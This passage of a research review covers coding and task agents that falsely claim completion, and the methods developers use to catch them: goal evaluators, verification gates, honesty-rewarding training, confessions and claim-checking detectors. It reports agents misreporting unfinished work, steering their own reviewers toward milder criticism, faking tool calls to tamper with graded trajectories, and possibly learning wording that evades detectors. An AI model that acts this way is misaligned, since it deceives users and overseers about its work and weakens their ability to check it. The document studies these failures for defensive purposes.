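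Checklists can also be too thorough. Opus 4.6 performed worse overall with Greenblatt's longest version because it spent too much time on unproductive steps, but without a thorough checklist it often skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter list and added separate checks outside the agent. The final setup mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. Greenblatt reports experience from regular use and gives no rates, so the size of each benefit is unknown.

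### A separate model that checks the goal

Agents can also misjudge completion by continuing too long. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines coding agents that keep checking a fix after it works. When an agent's own test first passed, the researchers asked whether it would submit. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the fix already passed the hidden tests.

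Claude Code's goal command has a separate model decide whether the agent should keep working. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user states a condition, such as that all the tests in a folder pass. Each time the agent finishes a turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation, then classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance. Codex has a similar feature, and OpenAI recommends giving it one objective, one stopping condition, and commands or files that prove progress.

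The evaluator in Claude Code cannot run commands or open files. It reads only the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A test run is good evidence because its result appears in the conversation. If the condition is that a review must be thorough, the evaluator may have little evidence except the agent's description.

Greenblatt found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism. The goal command avoids the problem with instructions because the user writes the condition, but the agent's description of its work can still mislead the reviewer.

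A separate judge can also end a run too soon. In *Done, But Still Working*, a second copy of the model, with no memory of the run, was given the reported problem, the current fix and the passing test result. It stopped 37% of runs and saved 14.0% of the cost, but the success rate fell by half a percentage point, which did not meet the researchers' quality standard. The loss is small, but this judge had a passing test, and many tasks offer no evidence as clear.

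### Checking the result directly

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) instead let an ordinary program decide whether a task was complete. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to another site in a shared data service within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. The program checked the destination every three seconds, independently of the agent.

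At first the program only observed. The file arrived on time in 33 of 56 runs, and the agents reported success in 21 of the other 23. In 20 of those 21 runs, the agent had checked something first. Six agents saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway, and five assumed the file had arrived because the transfer request had been submitted successfully.

The researchers then let the program block the report. If the file was missing, the system either sent the agent back with the correct destination or waited and checked again. All 56 files arrived, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. Without this gate, only 37 had eventually arrived, because four of the 23 missing files came late and the other 19 never did.

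Reports also became more reliable. In another 56 runs, the researchers slowed the transfer so that the first attempt always missed its deadline. The gate accepted 53 of these runs as complete after recovery and marked the other three as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109 completions it accepted across both sets of runs. For the two models with recorded bills, the gate added 5% to 17% to the cost.

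Some of the extra work may have come from better information, because the gate supplied the correct destination to agents that had used the wrong one. In a separate comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the exact destination, condition and deadline from the start:

| Instructions | Failures in 56 runs | Failures reported as complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 23 |
| Exact condition and deadline | 8 | 6 |

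The number of false reports fell mainly because clearer instructions prevented most of the failures. Agents still reported six of the eight remaining failures as successes, but eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

A Claude Sonnet 5 judge that read only the agent's record and final answer accepted none of the 23 failures in the first set of runs, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successes. That is too strict for a check that agents must pass before stopping, because it would have sent many of them back to finished work.

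The program serves the same purpose as the labour-market records that Eckman and colleagues used to check survey answers. Both cover only some facts. The program compared the copied file's size with the original's but did not inspect its contents. There is no equally simple test of whether a code review was careful.

### Rewarding honest admissions of failure

Unlike the changes above, training alters the model itself. After o3's false claims, OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or needed network access the model did not have. In other tasks, a browsing tool returned errors, or the user asked about an image that was not there.

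OpenAI then compared the two models:

| Measure of deception | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Responses in a sample representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, deception fell by 64% to 90%. In the sample of real use, it fell by 56%, according to a monitor that read the models' reasoning. About four fifths of the monitor's alarms were correct. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that models should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The benefit therefore seems to weaken on tasks less like those in training. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

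Later models still misreported ordinary unfinished work. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete and misled the user in 205 of those cases (93.6%). Smyth and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem.

The result does not show that OpenAI's training had no effect, because Smyth and colleagues did not test a baseline such as o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without the training. The tasks also differed. OpenAI rewarded admissions that a task was impossible, while the OverclaimBench agents could have finished their reviews but stopped early. A model could learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it never opened some files. The training may also have had effects that OverclaimBench does not measure, such as more honest reports about missing images.

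However, the 93.6% limits how much the training can have helped with these reviews. The share could not have exceeded 100% without the training, so the training can have made at most 14 of the 219 incomplete reviews more honest. It may also have helped agents finish other reviews, but OpenAI did not design it to make agents more thorough.

### Graders that see the trajectory

A grader that compares the final report with the trajectory could penalize a claim to have read 221 files when the agent opened only 175. Smyth and colleagues recommend making this comparison explicit, but they did not train a model with it. Even with access to the trajectory, a grader that gives a single score for the whole attempt could let a good finding outweigh a false statement about how the agent reached it.

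Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring the report separately from the task. They suggest testing a grader on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that is needlessly cautious. All three should receive the same task score, but the accurate report should receive the highest reporting score. The cautious version matters because a grader that only penalizes false claims rewards agents for reporting very little. An agent could avoid false claims about its coverage by never mentioning it, as many of the silent agents in OverclaimBench did.

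A harness should also keep its own log of the trajectory where the agent cannot change it, because agents can falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some agents expected the grader to inspect their trajectories and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

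OpenAI has also explored a method it calls confessions, in which the model answers and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this account only for honesty, so admitting a violation does not lower the answer's score.

The invented scores from the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens and a grader that believes most claims, show what such a channel can change. Suppose that an honest confession adds 0.20:

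| What the agent does | Task reward | Confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and truthfully confirms it | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Stops, claims completion and denies it later | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stops, claims completion and confesses | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Stops and discloses the gap in both places | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The agent now has a reason to admit the shortcut, but it still does best by stopping early and making a false claim in its report. The confession helps users only if the harness shows it to them. Developers also need a way to verify confessions during training, since a grader that accepts every confident denial would reward dishonesty in confessions too.

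### Tools that compare claims with evidence

Developers can also check reports after the agent has written them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to identify each checkable claim in a coding agent's report and compare it with the record of the work. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Across 2,356 claims in 409 reports, the results were:

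| Measure | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simple request did not. FaithDetector also made mistakes. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels, which they used as the correct answers, may share some of the tool's errors.

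The model judges that Advani tested on customer-service agents did much worse, with none scoring above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and were asked whether the agent had completed the whole task. Checking one claim at a time may be easier because the judge is less able to rely on a confident tone.

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false success from words and phrases in the agent's messages. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. Classifiers that used the sequence of app calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld, where agents report success through a database field. Long runs of read-only calls were a sign of false success.

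When each method flagged 10% of the customer-service runs for review, according to Advani, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best model judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two methods worked on different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in each mixture follows from the other figures:

share of false successes = share flagged × share of flags that are correct / share of false successes caught

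For the classifier, half the flags were correct, which gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, 58% were correct, which gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. With so many false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have caught only about 22% of them. The scores of 0.83 and 0.65 are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on these shares, and the classifier scores higher.

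The classifiers are fast enough to run on every task, at about a thousandth of a second each, but half their flags in this test were false alarms. They also depend on the vocabulary of a particular business. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best score was about 0.70. They are more useful for choosing which runs a person should inspect than for deciding whether a report is true.

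Training an agent to satisfy any of these tools could make the tool less reliable, because the agent could learn which wording avoids an alarm. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts changed, for both classifiers and model judges. Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.
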